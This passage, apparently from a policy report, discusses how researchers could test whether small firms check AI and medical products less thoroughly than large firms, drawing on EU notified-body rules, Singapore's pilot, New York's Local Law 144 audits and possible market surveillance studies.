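A safety comparison between goods that makers certify themselves and goods that notified bodies assess might show whether weaker checks lead to worse products. Raw defect rates would be misleading, though, because EU law sends the more dangerous products to notified bodies. Heart implants may cause more serious incidents than reading glasses regardless of who certified them. Recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for faults.

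A better comparison would follow the same kind of product before and after its assessment procedure changes. The EU is changing the procedure for laboratory diagnostics, such as cholesterol tests. Makers used to certify most of these products themselves, but under the new rules most will need assessment by a notified body, with the last deadlines at the end of 2029. If serious faults then become rarer among the products that newly need a notified body, but not among those that makers still certify themselves, outside assessment probably helped. That would still not show whether small makers test less than large ones.

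The pollution experiment in Gujarat has the same limitation. All the plants in it were small or medium-sized, so the results can't show whether large plants would have behaved better.

### Other explanations

Large firms may also test poorly. In Singapore's pilot, no participant had a suitable test data set ready, not even those in banking. Banks have compliance departments and can afford test data, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A large firm can also lose track of who is responsible for a product, while in a firm of 12 the person who built the tool may also answer customer complaints.

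Small firms might drop AI products instead of testing them less. The New York employer that stopped using its tools for local jobs did something similar, though its size is unknown. So did almost half of the medical device makers in the survey described earlier, most of which were small. If the firms least able to test leave the market, those that remain may test quite well. A survey of the remaining firms would make the rules look harmless to small firms, because it would miss those that had left.

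Customers may also demand more than the law requires. A month after Local Law 144 took effect, *Null Compliance* had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that the law did not cover. The vendors presumably published them because their customers needed audits or because the reports helped to sell the software. A small vendor with a bank as a customer may therefore have to test thoroughly even if the law doesn't require it. If it sells only to hotels with 40 employees, its customers probably won't know what to ask for. The pressure to test depends at least partly on the customers, so even a large vendor may feel little of it if it serves small hotels.

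Direct evidence would have to compare small and large firms that sell similar products to similar customers. Researchers would need to know how many test cases each firm used, the size of the smallest group, who judged the answers and what the firm did after a failure. Asking only whether firms test their AI would not be enough, because a firm that tried 50 CVs and one that tried 5,000 could both answer yes. To find out whether money was the reason for weaker checks, researchers would also need to know what the tests cost and which ones each firm had considered and rejected.

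From December 2027, market surveillance authorities could collect much of this evidence. An authority could request technical documentation from 50 small and 50 large providers of CV-screening software and run the same set of job applications through each product. If the small firms' files contained fewer test cases and their tools made more mistakes, that would be good evidence that small firms test less. If both groups had run equally small tests, a subsidy for small firms would leave much of the problem unsolved.
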